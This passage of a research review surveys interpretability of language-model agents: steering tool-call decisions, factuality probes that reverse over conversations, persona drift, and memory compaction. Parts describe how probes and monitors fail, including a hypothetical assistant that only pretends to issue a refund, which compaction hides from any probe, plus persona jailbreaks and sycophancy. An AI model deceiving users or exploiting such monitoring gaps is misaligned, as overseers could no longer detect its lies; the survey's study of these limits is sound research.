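where σ is the logistic function. If only the balance between the two groups mattered, β₀ would be zero and the model would call half the time at m = 0. In Qwen3.5-4B the fitted probability at m = 0 was 89%, and β₀ was positive in all six models. Shi and colleagues call this an intrinsic bias, independent of activation.

The "intrinsic" bias β₀ is independent only of the activations included in m. Any influence that is the same for every prompt ends up in β₀, including the effect of a shared format template, so part of the bias may come from the scaffold. The bias was detected in Qwen3.5-4B even before post-training, so post-training can't be its only source, but the prompt could still contribute. The value of β₀ also depends on which features go into m, although its sign was the same in 34 of the 36 combinations of model and autoencoder tested.

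Their correction is useful whatever the source of the bias. They added a constant vector designed to shift m by −β₀/β, which cancels the offset. In Qwen3.5-9B, accuracy rose from 37.6% to 54.6% on questions that needed no call and fell from 96.5% to 91.7% on questions that needed one. Adding an instruction to ask before acting raised accuracy on the no-call questions to 79.4% but cut it to 67.7% on the others. The vector did nothing for Gemma-3-4B and lowered Gemma-3-1B's overall accuracy. In the other four models, the same features and directions also worked on a second benchmark, ACEBench, where average accuracy on questions that needed no call rose from 58.5% to 71.5%. All of these tests measured single decisions on short prompts, and ACEBench had only 100 questions per model.

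### From short prompts to agent conversations

*How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* also tests μ further from its original setting, first by changing the tool and topic to web search, SQL database queries, and email. The researchers kept the direction of μ but rescaled its length to match the typical difference between calling and not calling in each new domain. Adding the rescaled vector caused a call on all 300 test prompts that had not led to one, and subtracting it stopped the call on all 300 that had. A random vector of the same length changed none of these decisions. But the prompts kept the original scaffold layout and again differed by one verb, so this is better evidence that the vector works across tools than across scaffolds.

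Other studies also suggest that different tools partly share a direction. In *Tunable Tool-Call Rates in LLM Agents via Representation Steering* (2026), one direction from a scaffold with several tools controlled how often Qwen3-4B called a search engine, a calculator and a Python interpreter. In *Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering*, Chen, Siu and colleagues (2026) computed a separate vector for each tool in five models and found cosine similarities of 0.32 to 0.64. They emphasise how distinct the vectors are, but unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions have a similarity close to zero, so these values are also consistent with a shared component that could influence the decision to call any tool.

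The harder test of μ used τ²-Bench, a benchmark of simulated customer-service conversations. The prompts ran from 5,385 to 15,690 tokens, offered 16 to 43 tools, and included the agent's earlier calls and their results. The researchers applied the coding vector at its original length, at one decision point in each conversation. Subtracting it stopped 36.7% of the calls that Qwen3-8B would have made (73 of 199), and adding it caused a call on 70.0% of the turns where the model would have replied in text. For a random vector, the figures were 1.5% and 0.0%.

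So a direction that the researchers found by changing one verb in coding prompts still has a specific effect in a working agent, but it no longer settles the decision. The other models also showed partial control, in no consistent pattern:

| Model | Prompts used to compute the vector | Calls stopped | Calls caused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Coding | 61.3% | 83.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | Coding | 36.7% | 70.0% |
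| Qwen3-14B | Coding | 97.0% | 73.0% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | Telecom conversations | 88.4% | 7.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Coding | 91.3% | 69.0% |
| Mistral-Small-3.2-24B | Telecom conversations | 75.0% | 92.0% |
| Granite-3.3-8B | Coding | 95.5% | 45.0% |

Qwen3-8B, the model that the researchers analysed most closely, was the hardest to stop from calling. Qwen3.5-4B gave the oddest result. Its vector came from telecom conversations in the same benchmark and was tested on telecom conversations, yet adding it caused a call only 7.5% of the time. Computing a vector on agent conversations evidently doesn't guarantee control over calling in those conversations. The paper's summary table obscures this result because it averages the two figures for each model, which gives Qwen3.5-4B an unremarkable 47.9%.

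### Why the control is only partial

The vector may still push in the right direction, but on decisions that are less close. In the agent conversations, subtracting μ lowered the marker's logit by 5.55 on average, about three quarters of the drop in the coding prompts, but it stopped only about a third of the calls. The model probably favoured many of these calls by a wider margin, because the customer wanted something that only a tool could provide. Chen and colleagues found a similar pattern on short tasks. Their vector cut Llama-3.1-8B's tool calls from 1.93 to 0.35 per question in maths, which the model can often do unaided. On questions that required up-to-date information, it cut them only from 2.05 to 1.50, and accuracy fell by 11 points.

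The results for adding μ are harder to explain this way. The marker's logit rose by 19.42 on average, more than two and a half times the rise in the coding prompts, yet 30% of the turns didn't change. The model picks the token with the highest logit, but the researchers report only the marker's logit. The vector may have raised other tokens' logits as well, or the marker's logit may have started much further below the highest one than it did in the coding prompts.

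The researchers may also have used the wrong gain (the number they multiply the vector by). They rescaled μ for web search, SQL and email but not for the agent conversations. They tested more than one gain only on requests with no explicit instruction to act, such as questions that begin "Is it true that". Raising the gain from 1 to 1.5 increased the share of calls stopped from 93.1% to 100% in Qwen3-8B, and from 35.5% to 88.5in Granite. Granite's vector stopped few calls at a gain of 1 mostly because it was too short, not because it failed to transfer. A larger gain might also stop more calls in the agent conversations, but it is less specific, since a random vector at 1.5 stopped 16.2% of Qwen3-8B's calls.

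A third explanation is that an agent can reach the same decision by another route. Even in the coding prompts, the decision isn't confined to a small circuit. An automated search found 18 components that restored the whole effect when patched into analysis prompts, but random sets of the same size restored 98% of it. Replacing those 18 components in execution prompts removed only 60% of the effect. In the coding prompts, all this activity converges on the last token by layer 24. In a long conversation, later layers can also attend to previous calls and their results, and some of that information might determine the decision without passing through μ.

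To separate these explanations, researchers could take the whole layer-24 activation from a turn where the agent calls a tool and patch it into a turn where it writes text. If nearly every decision flipped, the decision would still pass through that point, and a refitted or longer vector should control it again. If many didn't flip, the decision would also depend on another mechanism. That wouldn't be surprising, since researchers failed to localise the decision at all in the web agents described in a later section.

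The format of the agent's output also affects how well steering works. Chen and colleagues had their models begin every step with a heading, such as "Reasoning" or "Code", and computed vectors at the symbol that opens the heading. In Llama-3.1-8B on maths questions, a vector from this format removed 63.9% of tool calls when the scaffold used JSON, a structured data format, instead of headings. A vector from the JSON format removed only 15.5% of calls in the heading format. Transfer between two scaffolds can therefore be much better in one direction than in the other. Chen and colleagues suggest that steering works because the heading concentrates the decision in a single token. The marker does the same for Qwen3-8B, but only with reasoning switched off. A model that reasons before it acts may decide at an earlier token, and μ comes from just one position.

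Studies of *which* tool a model calls show a similar loss of control, though the cause is more ordinary. In *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) averaged the activations on two or three example requests for each tool, then added the difference between two tools' averages at the last token of the prompt. This switched the call to the intended tool in 56% to 78% of cases on a made-up list of 15 tools, and in 31% to 43% of cases in stored conversations from τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-Bench. On lists of 150 tools, success in three models fell to 20% to 25%.

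Most of that last drop comes from the tools' names. The intervention at the final layer affects only the first token of the output, and the model generates the rest of the name from the unaltered prompt. Steering from "get_weather" to "get_news" therefore does nothing, because both start with "get". On the long lists, at least 90% of the failures began with the right word but ended in the wrong name. If Wu and colleagues had scored only complete names, they could have mistaken this for a weakening of the model's internal representation. Renaming the tools could make the same steering vector succeed or fail.

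### Changing a decision and correcting it

In the tool-call study, the researchers counted any change in the first token as a success and did not measure whether the resulting call was good. Li and Li (2026) examined this question in *When Does Correction Become Repair?*, using When2Call, where a model can call a tool, answer directly, ask for information or decline. With four options, a model that abandons a wrong action can easily choose another wrong one. Li and Li used a probe to detect likely errors and steered the model only on prompts the probe flagged.

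In Phi-3.5-mini, the probe flagged 200 prompts on which the model was wrong. Steering changed the decision on 153 of them, 107 to the right action and 46 to a different wrong one. The probe also flagged 93 prompts on which the model was already right, and steering made 52 of those decisions wrong. The net gain was 55 correct decisions. The share of flagged correct decisions that steering made wrong stayed above half even when the researchers required the probe to be 90% confident.

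The results for Qwen3-8B were better. Li and Li targeted 87 cases in which the model should have declined but called a tool. Steering stopped the tool call in 52 of them, and in 38 of those 52 the model correctly declined. Steering changed none of the 211 decisions that were already right into wrong ones, but the probe flagged only 6 of these, too few to show that steering is safe when it is applied to correct decisions. Qwen3-8B was the only one of three models to pass the criteria Li and Li had set in advance. Qwen3-4B and Gemma-2-9B also improved, but with too few cases to rule out chance. *Tunable Tool-Call Rates in LLM Agents via Representation Steering* adds some encouraging evidence, because the extra searches were concentrated on questions about obscure subjects that the model couldn't answer by itself.

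Li and Li also compared their vectors with random ones. In the three models with preregistered tests, none of 59 random vectors did as well as the real one. In Llama-3.1-8B, 5 of 20 random vectors did. In Mistral-7B, the real vector corrected a net 12 decisions, while random vectors averaged 29 and the real vector with its sign reversed corrected 19. The Mistral vector improved the model's decisions, but this isn't evidence that its direction represents anything about tool use.

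## How conversation history and memory change what a direction means

In long agent conversations, the tool-call vector lost some of its control over the model but still had the expected kind of effect, whereas other directions can reverse. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, built a probe that separated true from false answers in Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, and tracked its scores over several conversations. On questions about the conversation's topic, the probe came to score false answers as more factual than true ones.

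### The probe and its margin

The researchers needed questions that a probe couldn't classify by detecting the word "yes". They had a language model write yes/no questions and rewrite each one so that the opposite answer was true, then filtered the results by hand. Some questions were generic, with answers that no conversation should change, such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?" Others were about the topic of a particular conversation, such as "Do you experience qualia?", where qualia are subjective experiences.

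Gemma received every question twice, once with "Yes" filled in as its answer and once with "No", and the researchers recorded the activations at that word. The probe therefore judges an answer that is already in the text and doesn't predict what Gemma would reply. They fitted it by logistic regression on 90% of the generic questions, kept the rest for testing, and summarised its performance with a margin:

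margin = Σ [φ(qᵢ, aᵢ⁺) − φ(qᵢ, aᵢ⁻)]

Here φ is the probe's score for an answer, and a higher score means "more factual". For question qᵢ, aᵢ⁺ is the true answer and aᵢ⁻ is the false one. The table gives a worked example with two questions and invented scores.

| | True answer | False answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1, no conversation | +3 | −2 | +5 |
| Question 2, no conversation | +1 | −2 | +3 |
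| Question 1, after a conversation | −3 | +1 | −4 |
| Question 2, after a conversation | −1 | 0 | −1 |

The margin falls from 8 to −5. Lowering all four original scores equally would have left it at 8, so the scores of true and false answers must have moved by different amounts, and a new threshold can't repair the probe. But because the margin is a sum, a few large reversals could make it negative even if the probe still ranked most questions correctly.

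### From opposite day to chakras

In the first test, a scripted user announced that it was opposite day and asked for the opposite of every real answer. Two example questions followed, both with false answers. The gap between the probe's scores for true and false answers shrank after the announcement and reversed after the examples. Gemma's accuracy on general facts fell from 99.0% to 11.8%, so the probe may have been detecting which answer the situation called for, which is normally the true one when the prompt contains no conversation. A probe for ethical answers, built the same way, also reversed.

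The researchers therefore refitted the probe, adding opposite-day versions of the generic questions to its training data, so that it had to pick out the true answer whether or not the instructions called for one. They used this more robust probe in the remaining experiments.

They then replayed two conversations that Gemma had not written, inserting them into the prompt as if it had. One was a published exchange about whether a model is conscious. In the other, the model explains the spiritual power of chakras (energy centres in the body, according to some religious traditions) and eventually describes itself as a god. Gemma's accuracy changed as follows:

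| Questions | No conversation | After consciousness conversation | After chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Model identity | 90.0% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | not tested |
| Chakras | 77.8% | not tested | 0% |

The probe's margins followed the same pattern, staying roughly constant for generic questions but turning negative for questions about the topic of the conversation. This held in nearly every layer where the probe could detect factuality in the first place. A company that rechecked its probe with a few general facts would miss the problem. Reversing the probe's sign would correct its readings on the topic questions but make its readings on the generic ones wrong.

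The reversal didn't depend on who had written the conversation, since the margin turned negative again when the researchers repeated the user's side of the consciousness conversation and let Gemma write its own replies. In a scripted argument between two copies of a model, one claiming to be conscious and the other denying it, the margin swung back and forth as the speaker changed.

As a correction, the researchers added an exchange to the chakras conversation in which the user asks the model to review its replies and the model criticises them. The margin for chakra questions moved back towards the true answers but did not become positive. Unexpectedly, the margin for general facts fell, though Gemma still answered 94.8% of them correctly.

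Stories moved the margins much less than the conversations did. A science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun barely moved them. A story about a language model that has the tested model's name and becomes conscious moved them more.

The 12-billion-parameter Gemma showed similar but weaker reversals, and the 4-billion-parameter version showed little change. This could reflect size, or the small model's weaker ability to process long text. Outside the Gemma family, the researchers reproduced only the opposite-day result, in Qwen3 14B. That model answered 52.2% of the consciousness questions correctly with no conversation, so there was no reliable pattern for a conversation to reverse.

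The researchers steered with a different direction, fitted at the token just before the answer, that predicted whether the correct answer was "yes". Adding it made Gemma more likely to say "yes" with no conversation and after the consciousness conversation, but more likely to say "no" after the chakras conversation. So a steering vector can work as intended in one long conversation and have the opposite effect in another. Because this vector acts at a different position from the factuality probe, the experiment doesn't show whether the probe's direction has any causal role.

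### Belief, role-play or a mislabelled probe

Lampinen and colleagues conclude that the activations follow the role Gemma is playing, and that its underlying knowledge hasn't changed. In the scripted argument, Gemma's apparent belief reversed with every change of speaker, which counts against the idea that it had really come to believe what the conversation said. The stories also fit the role explanation. Like Gemma's turns in a conversation, a story appears in the prompt as Gemma's own reply, but it doesn't cast Gemma as someone who holds the strange view. The stories and conversations differed in other ways too, so this comparison is only suggestive.

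Role-play may affect how a model treats truth. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) tested personas from periods with different worldviews. Adopting a persona shifted the models' internal representations of truth, but only partially.

It is also possible that the probe never measured factuality. The original probe clearly didn't, since a game of opposite day reversed it. Such failures also occur outside conversations. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes trained on simple statements were nearly perfect from layer 4, yet in layers 4 to 10 they ranked almost every true statement below the false ones when the statements contained "not". The problem disappeared in the middle layers. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) evaluated eight existing probes on models playing characters who assert falsehoods. Many failed, but a new probe still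 separated true statements from false ones. In that setting, at least, the activations still contained the information, and the probes that failed were measuring something that only tends to accompany truth.

The role-play and mislabelled-probe explanations are compatible and probably both right. A refitted probe that tracks what the current speaker would treat as true would produce all the main results. On opposite day, the speaker says false things but is only playing a game, while a believer in chakras sincerely holds unusual views about chakras and ordinary ones about sound in space. To test this, researchers could train a probe on topic questions from many conversations and try it on a new conversation. If it still picked out the true answers, the model would have represented the facts all along. If no probe could, the case for a deeper change would be much stronger.

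### Reversal without role-play

Role-play can't explain every reversal. In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026) trained probes on single questions to detect when a question can't be answered from the information given. They then applied the probes to 423 conversations in which a user reveals the requirements of an ordinary task, such as a maths problem or a small program, one message at a time. The probes should have detected missing information until the user had given enough to complete the task.

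In the middle and later layers of three of the four models, AUROC was between 0.20 and 0.55, so at its worst the probe ranked cases mostly in the wrong order. It classified the information as sufficient one to two turns too early in 74% to 98% of conversations. The direction that separated complete from incomplete conversations was 57° to 81° away from all the single-question directions, where 90° would mean no overlap. The model's own replies contributed to the mismatch in at least one case, Granite 4.1 8B, where removing them from the context raised the old probe's best AUROC from 0.789 to 0.829.

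Refitting the probes on conversations raised AUROC to about 0.93, but a classifier that saw only the words in the user's messages, with no access to the model, reached 0.91. When Kamiński and colleagues compared conversations at the same turn number, the two methods were about equally good. A successful refit therefore doesn't prove that the probe has recovered the model's original representation, because the probe may have learned to recognise the wording of the new inputs.

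### Representations that form in the prompt

Reversal is one example of how text in the prompt can rearrange a model's representations. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, assigned familiar words to the points of a grid or ring without regard to the words' usual meanings. They then walked at random between neighbouring points, recorded each word they reached, and gave the resulting sequence to Llama 3.1 8B. As the sequence grew longer, the activations for neighbouring words became more similar, until their arrangement resembled the grid or ring.

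*Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) replicated this result but found that models often couldn't use the new arrangement flexibly. In some cases, the arrangement formed early and then degraded as the sequence continued. The rearrangement does occur, but the model's behaviour may not depend on it.

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, offer a quantitative account of how context and steering combine. In their account, both change the model's "belief" about which concept applies, such as which character it is supposed to be. Examples in the prompt add evidence for a concept, while steering changes how probable the model takes the concept to be before it sees any evidence. As examples accumulate in the prompt, the probability of the new behaviour rises along an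 S-shaped curve, and steering shifts the curve. One way to write such a curve is

P = σ(b + am + γN^(1−α))

where N is the number of examples, m is the steering strength, b is the starting tendency, and a, γ and α are fitted constants. Suppose b = −4 and steering adds 1 to the sum in brackets. With no examples, steering raises P from 1.8% to 4.7%. Once the examples have added 4, the same steering raises P from 50% to 73%. An intervention that seems useless on a short prompt could therefore have a large effect later, with no change in the vector or the model.

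This formula can't explain why steering Gemma had the reverse effect after the chakras conversation, because am pushes in the same direction in every context. Either a itself depends on the conversation, or the later layers respond differently to the same direction.

### Drift along a persona direction

A conversation can also move a model along a direction without changing what the direction means. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) prompted three open models to play 275 characters, from consultants to ghosts, and averaged the activations over each character's replies. They subtracted the average over characters from the average for each model's ordinary replies. The resulting direction, the Assistant Axis, points from role-play towards the trained assistant. Steering away from the assistant end made models more likely to claim a human past or an invented name.

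Lu and colleagues ran 100 conversations of up to 15 turns in each of four areas, using other language models as simulated users. Replies stayed near the assistant end of the axis in conversations about coding and writing, but drifted away in therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about AI. The content of the user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far it moved from the previous reply. Much of the apparent drift may therefore come from what users say late in such conversations, with little gradual build-up inside the model. *When Cosine Similarity Fails to Reflect Linearly Accessible Structure in Dialogue Models* (2026) likewise found that persona-related change did not systematically accumulate over a dialogue, although the personas did become harder to tell apart in two of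 its three models.

The position on the axis has some practical value. Models that had moved further from the assistant end in one reply were more likely to answer a harmful request in the next (correlations of 0.39 to 0.52). To stop the drift, Lu and colleagues put a floor under the projection:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here h is the activation, v is the axis scaled to length 1, ⟨h, v⟩ is the projection of h onto the axis, and τ is the floor. If τ is 2 and the projection is 0.5, the rule adds 1.5v and the projection becomes 2. If the projection is 3, the rule adds nothing. Applying the rule in several layers at once cut harmful replies to persona-based jailbreaks by nearly 60% without lowering overall benchmark performance.

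In a coding agent, restoring the projection onto the Assistant Axis did not restore the behaviour. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) took snapshots of real coding sessions and asked the model unrelated questions, such as its favourite programming language. Another model scored each reply from 0 to 3 for how much it sounded like the trained assistant, which usually says it has no preferences. When they steered Qwen 3 32B back along the axis, its projection recovered but its score fell by 0.24. They steered at only one layer and with three nonzero strengths, so a better intervention might have worked. Even so, a monitor that measured only the projection would have indicated a recovery that did not appear in the replies.

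### What memory designs put before the model

A scaffold can keep an agent's full history, replace it with a summary, or store notes and retrieve some of them later. Claude Code, Codex CLI and several other widely used scaffolds mostly rely on summaries, according to *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026). When the context window is nearly full, the scaffold has a model summarise the work so far, discards the old text and continues from the summary, a process called compaction. Whatever the summary leaves out no longer reaches the model (*Context Compaction Theory*, 2026).

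For a probe, this has an exact consequence. Let H be the history, S its summary and q the text that follows. Before compaction, the activations are f(H, q), and afterwards they are f(S, q). Many different histories can produce the same summary, and *Meta-Cognitive Memory Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes the agent's resulting picture of the world as a mixture over all of them:

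P(state | S) = Σ P(H | S) P(state | H)

Suppose the customer-service assistant issues a refund in one conversation and only pretends to in another, and compaction replaces both conversations with the summary "refund request resolved". If the same text follows, the activations are identical from then on, so no probe can distinguish the honest history from the dishonest one. The company could detect the lie only by running its probe before compaction or by keeping the original text.

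A summary can also remove a harmful influence. In *Reset Is Not Recovery*, Shnaidman (2026) had a simulated user repeatedly insist on a wrong answer, then measured how much of the effect remained after various repairs. The study covered 14 combinations of seven models and two question sets. When the whole history stayed in the prompt, telling the model to ignore it or having the user retract the claim restored normal behaviour in only 2 or 3 combinations. A neutral summary restored it in 11. Deleting the history restored it in all 14, as expected, because little was left to influence the answer. The weak effect of retraction resembles the partial recovery in the chakras experiment, though Shnaidman measured answers, not activations.

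Those summaries deliberately left out the user's advocacy, which an agent's ordinary summaries may include. Across 169 compactions in 57 real sessions, Ding and colleagues found that the average drift from the assistant's usual manner changed by only −0.03 on their 3-point scale, so compaction neither reset the drift nor made it worse. Text from unrelated coding sessions caused similar drift, so a summary may preserve enough of the general character of the work to sustain the drift.

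Memories extracted from a conversation can influence a model more than the conversation itself. *Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to go along with the user at the expense of accuracy. In *Recalling Too Well* (2026), sycophancy on science questions was 3.9% with extracted memories and 2.4% when the original chat appeared in the same memory format. On moral questions, the rates were 31.2% and 21.4%. Lost detail doesn't seem to be the reason, because compressed versions of the chat produced less sycophancy than the extracted memories at every length tested. Accurate memories can also cause errors. *Memadapter* (2026) tested only accurate and relevant memories, and adding them cut accuracy from 96.0% to 77.3%. Its questions came from benchmarks designed to reveal this kind of error, so the drop in ordinary use is probably smaller.

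Studies of activations under different memory designs are much rarer. The closest is *Memory Control Signals Emerge Before Action in Long Horizon Agents* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026). They recorded Qwen3.5-9B's activations just before each action in 2,521 agent trajectories. Using another model's labels, they trained probes to predict whether the agent needed to compress the history and whether it needed to recover evidence no longer in view. The table gives the probes' AUROC when the model read different amounts of history.

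| Text in the prompt besides the task | Tokens, relative to full history | Need to compress | Need for earlier evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 100% | 0.829 | 0.780 |
| Two latest steps | 26% | 0.776 | 0.761 |
| Two latest steps and selected earlier ones | 66% | 0.832 | 0.769 |

Most of the signal remains decodable with a quarter of the text. But these numbers measure how well a probe can do under each design, and a company that switches designs also needs to know whether its *existing* probe still works. Part of the change may be easy to correct. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) found that adding or removing a persona prompt shifts Gemma 2 9B's residual stream by a large constant offset. Subtracting each setting's average activation would remove such an offset without labelled examples, but it would not correct a reversed direction.

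None of these studies tests whether a fixed factuality probe still works when a summary or memory file replaces the full conversation, so we can only infer how the findings of Lampinen and colleagues apply to agent memory. Similar reversals are plausible with a full history, because it contains the model's earlier claims in its own turns, as the replayed conversations did. They may be less likely with notes that come back as a tool result, because these look more like a document, and the stories had little effect. But those stories were openly fictional, whereas a scaffold presents notes as reliable, and the sycophancy results suggest that models give them a lot of weight.

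Researchers could test this with the existing questions by presenting the chakras conversation as full history, as a summary and as retrieved notes, then comparing the margins. They would have to include questions about chakras, since general facts might show no problem in any of the three formats. A probe's errors in long contexts can also have other causes, which the section on monitors covers. The problem also affects sparse autoencoders, because researchers usually assume that each feature keeps the same meaning throughout a text.

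## When a tool or a retrieved document does the work

A long conversation can change what a direction in the activations means. Tools and retrieved documents can instead leave a mechanism intact but supply the answer another way, so disabling the mechanism barely changes the system's output.

### Arithmetic with and without a calculator

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, traced how Llama 3 8B completes prompts such as "226 − 68 =". A few attention heads copy information about the numbers and the operator to the last token. From layer 16 onwards, feedforward neurons at that token raise the logits of possible answers, each according to a crude rule. One neuron, for example, responds when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180. No single rule gives the answer, but enough of them together favour 158. The circuit accounted for 96% of the model's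 performance on problems it could solve, and about 200 neurons (1.5%) in each of the later layers were enough. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) describes the neurons of an older model, GPT-J, as periodic functions of the sum, but also finds them at the last token.

The finding holds up well when the same problem is written in another form. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, compared symbols, word problems and Python code that the model had to evaluate by itself, and found that the model uses a shared set of neurons for all three. When Llama 3 8B solved a problem as code or words but failed on the symbolic version, copying these neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one corrected more than 97% of the errors in addition and subtraction. The neurons' roles were less stable, since only 31% followed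 the same type of rule in all three formats. Still, the finding would probably remain usable with a scaffold that only rewords arithmetic problems.

A calculator changes what the model has to do. The model first has to decide whether to call it. In the coding prompts of *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, that decision depends on the last token's activation at layer 24. The model then has to write "226 − 68" as the argument, which requires copying two numbers and choosing an operator, but not subtracting. When the result comes back, the model has to copy "158" into its reply. *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026) describes a small set of attention heads that copy a needed token from far back in the text. Disabling those heads makes models much less factual on long contexts.

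What would happen if someone disabled the arithmetic neurons in a model with a calculator? A rough formula for the system's accuracy is

accuracy = c·t + (1 − c)·m

where c is the share of problems on which the model uses the calculator's result, t is its accuracy on those, and m is its accuracy unaided. Llama 3 8B solved 75.4% of Naganna and colleagues' multiplication problems in symbols. Suppose it used a calculator 90% of the time and was then right 99% of the time. The system's accuracy would be 96.6%. Disabling the arithmetic neurons completely would cost the model alone 75.4 points, but would cost the system only 7.5.

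This assumes that the neurons do nothing else the system needs. They might also help write the argument for the calculator call, or the model might compare the calculator's result with its own estimate. Nobody seems to have run the experiment with a real calculator.

The closest causal evidence comes from models reading their own written reasoning. *The Readout Shortcut* (Liu, 2026) used school maths problems that three small models (1 to 2 billion parameters) had already solved. Liu replaced the final answer in each model's reasoning with a wrong number, then had the model state the answer. Accuracy fell to 8% in Qwen and Llama and 1% in Gemma, even though the earlier steps were all correct. When Liu instead cut the reasoning off just before the answer, accuracy was 40% in Qwen, 18% in Llama and 6% in Gemma. The models could therefore finish some of these calculations, but mostly didn't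 when there was a number to copy.

The wording before a wrong number also affected how often Qwen copied it. Qwen did so 89% of the time after "the answer is", 45% when the number stood alone, and 21% after "Note:". If tool results work the same way, the label a scaffold puts on a result could affect whether the model copies it or calculates the answer itself. Models with 7 to 8 billion parameters copied wrong numbers less often, so the effect may be weaker in the models that companies use as agents.

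Studies differ on how much models rely on real tool outputs. In *Tools Fail* (2024), models given a broken calculator tended to copy its wrong results and invent a justification. *When to Trust Tools?* (2026) examined models that alternate between reasoning and tool calls on maths problems. In 40% to 60% of their wrong answers, the models' reasoning contradicted the tool, and in over half of the conflicts they favoured their own reasoning. A calculator does not fully replace internal calculation in such a model, so disabling the arithmetic neurons could still change many of its answers.

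### A fact recalled or copied

In the Space Needle example, the original finding identified the feedforward blocks at the last token of the landmark's name. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software fetches relevant documents and adds them to the prompt. If the prompt already contains a page about the Space Needle, the model only has to find "Seattle" and copy it. An agent with a search tool must first decide to search, then write a query.

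Wadhwa, Seetharaman and colleagues (2024), in *From RAGs to rich parameters*, were among the first to measure how much this reduces the use of stored knowledge. They gave Llama-2 7B factual prompts with and without a short passage that contained the answer once, and applied the same corrupt-and-restore method as the Space Needle experiment. Restoring the feedforward output at the subject's last token raised the answer's probability by 0.2 without the passage and by 0.0375 with it, or 81% less.

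That comparison used only 50 prompts, and the two conditions weren't equivalent. The researchers corrupted only the subject when there was no passage, but corrupted both the subject and the whole passage when there was one, so a single restored activation had more corruption to undo. Another measure, the subject's contribution to the last token through attention, fell by only 38% in Llama-2, but by 85% in Phi-2, a smaller model. *Quantifying reliance on external information over parametric knowledge during Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2024) also reports a reduction, on more than 1,200 facts, but doesn't establish its size.

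Wadhwa and colleagues also blocked attention between particular tokens while the passage was present. Blocking the last token's attention to the subject lowered the answer's probability by less than 5%, while blocking its attention to the answer word in the passage lowered it by up to 20% in Llama-2 and 25% in Phi-2. Their conclusion that the last token relies solely on the passage is too strong, because much of the probability remained even after the second block and could have come from memory or from other tokens that had already attended to the answer word.

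Later work found that models use largely separate circuits to answer from a passage and to answer from memory. In *On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering*, Basu, Morariu and colleagues (2025) changed "Seattle" to "New York" in a passage to see which components the model used when it answered from the text. About 10 attention heads accounted for nearly all of the effect. Answering from memory took more than 30 heads, and feedforward blocks played a larger role.

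Either circuit can stay active when the other provides the answer. Basu and colleagues found that heads which locate the answer in the passage still attended to it strongly when the model answered from memory. In *ReDeEP* (2024), feedforward blocks kept adding stored knowledge when a document was present, and added more when the model hallucinated. Activity in the recall components therefore doesn't establish that they produced the answer.

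Disabling components is a better test. Pandere, Ranka and colleagues (2026), in *Rewired or Gated?*, did this in three families of models with 3 to 4 billion parameters, using prompts that contained false statements, such as the claim that Lionel Messi plays basketball. Disabling the five most important "context heads" cut the rate at which the base models followed the false statement by 31 to 83 percentage points. Disabling five "memory heads" raised that rate by only 4 to 25 points, and disabling random heads in the same layers barely changed it.

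These prompts made the text contradict the stored fact. If a page and the model's memory both supply "Seattle", disabling either route may change nothing, because the other still gives the right answer. A researcher could then wrongly conclude that neither matters. Altering the page and checking whether the answer changes to match helps show which one an agent used.

### When the document and the stored fact conflict

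In these experiments the models usually followed the document, though how often depended heavily on how it was presented. The instruction-tuned models in Pandere and colleagues' study followed a false claim 22% to 37% of the time when it was one terse sentence, and 88% to 99% of the time when it was a coherent passage, which is much more like a retrieved web page.

In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) tested 31 models by putting a single false sentence before each question. The models gave the memorised answer rather than the false one 24% of the time on average, with rates ranging from 7% for the founders of companies to 58% for official languages. Some of the low rates are misleading because small models had never learned the facts.

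The same study shows how easily a scaffold could change how often a model answers from memory rather than from the prompt. With the false claim unchanged, rewording the question changed how often Qwen3-14B gave the memorised answer by 95 percentage points. Adding about 128 tokens on plant cells between the claim and the question raised one Pythia model's use of the claim from 29% to 93%, but lowered it by up to 39 percentage points in the Ministral-3 family. A company could therefore switch its assistant from one mechanism to the other by moving a retrieved document further from the question.

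A model can retain a memorised fact even when it answers from a retrieved document that contradicts it. Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson (2026), in *To Copy or Not to Copy*, chose questions that three small models could answer from memory, then added a misleading document. The models almost never gave the memorised answer, partly because they were instructed to copy from the document if they could. The researchers then added a steering vector at the false answer's token. At the best layer, this restored the memorised answer in 66% of cases in Gemma 2 2B, 74% in T5Gemma 2B and 25% in OLMo 2 1B. In Gemma, the vector reduced attention to the false answer and increased attention to the question's subject, which suggests that the original recall mechanism had resumed.

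Restoring recall was harder than causing copying. It took a vector ten times as strong, worked only at the false answer's token, and made the output less fluent. Causing copying worked at several positions with little loss of fluency.

### The same chart, read through a tool

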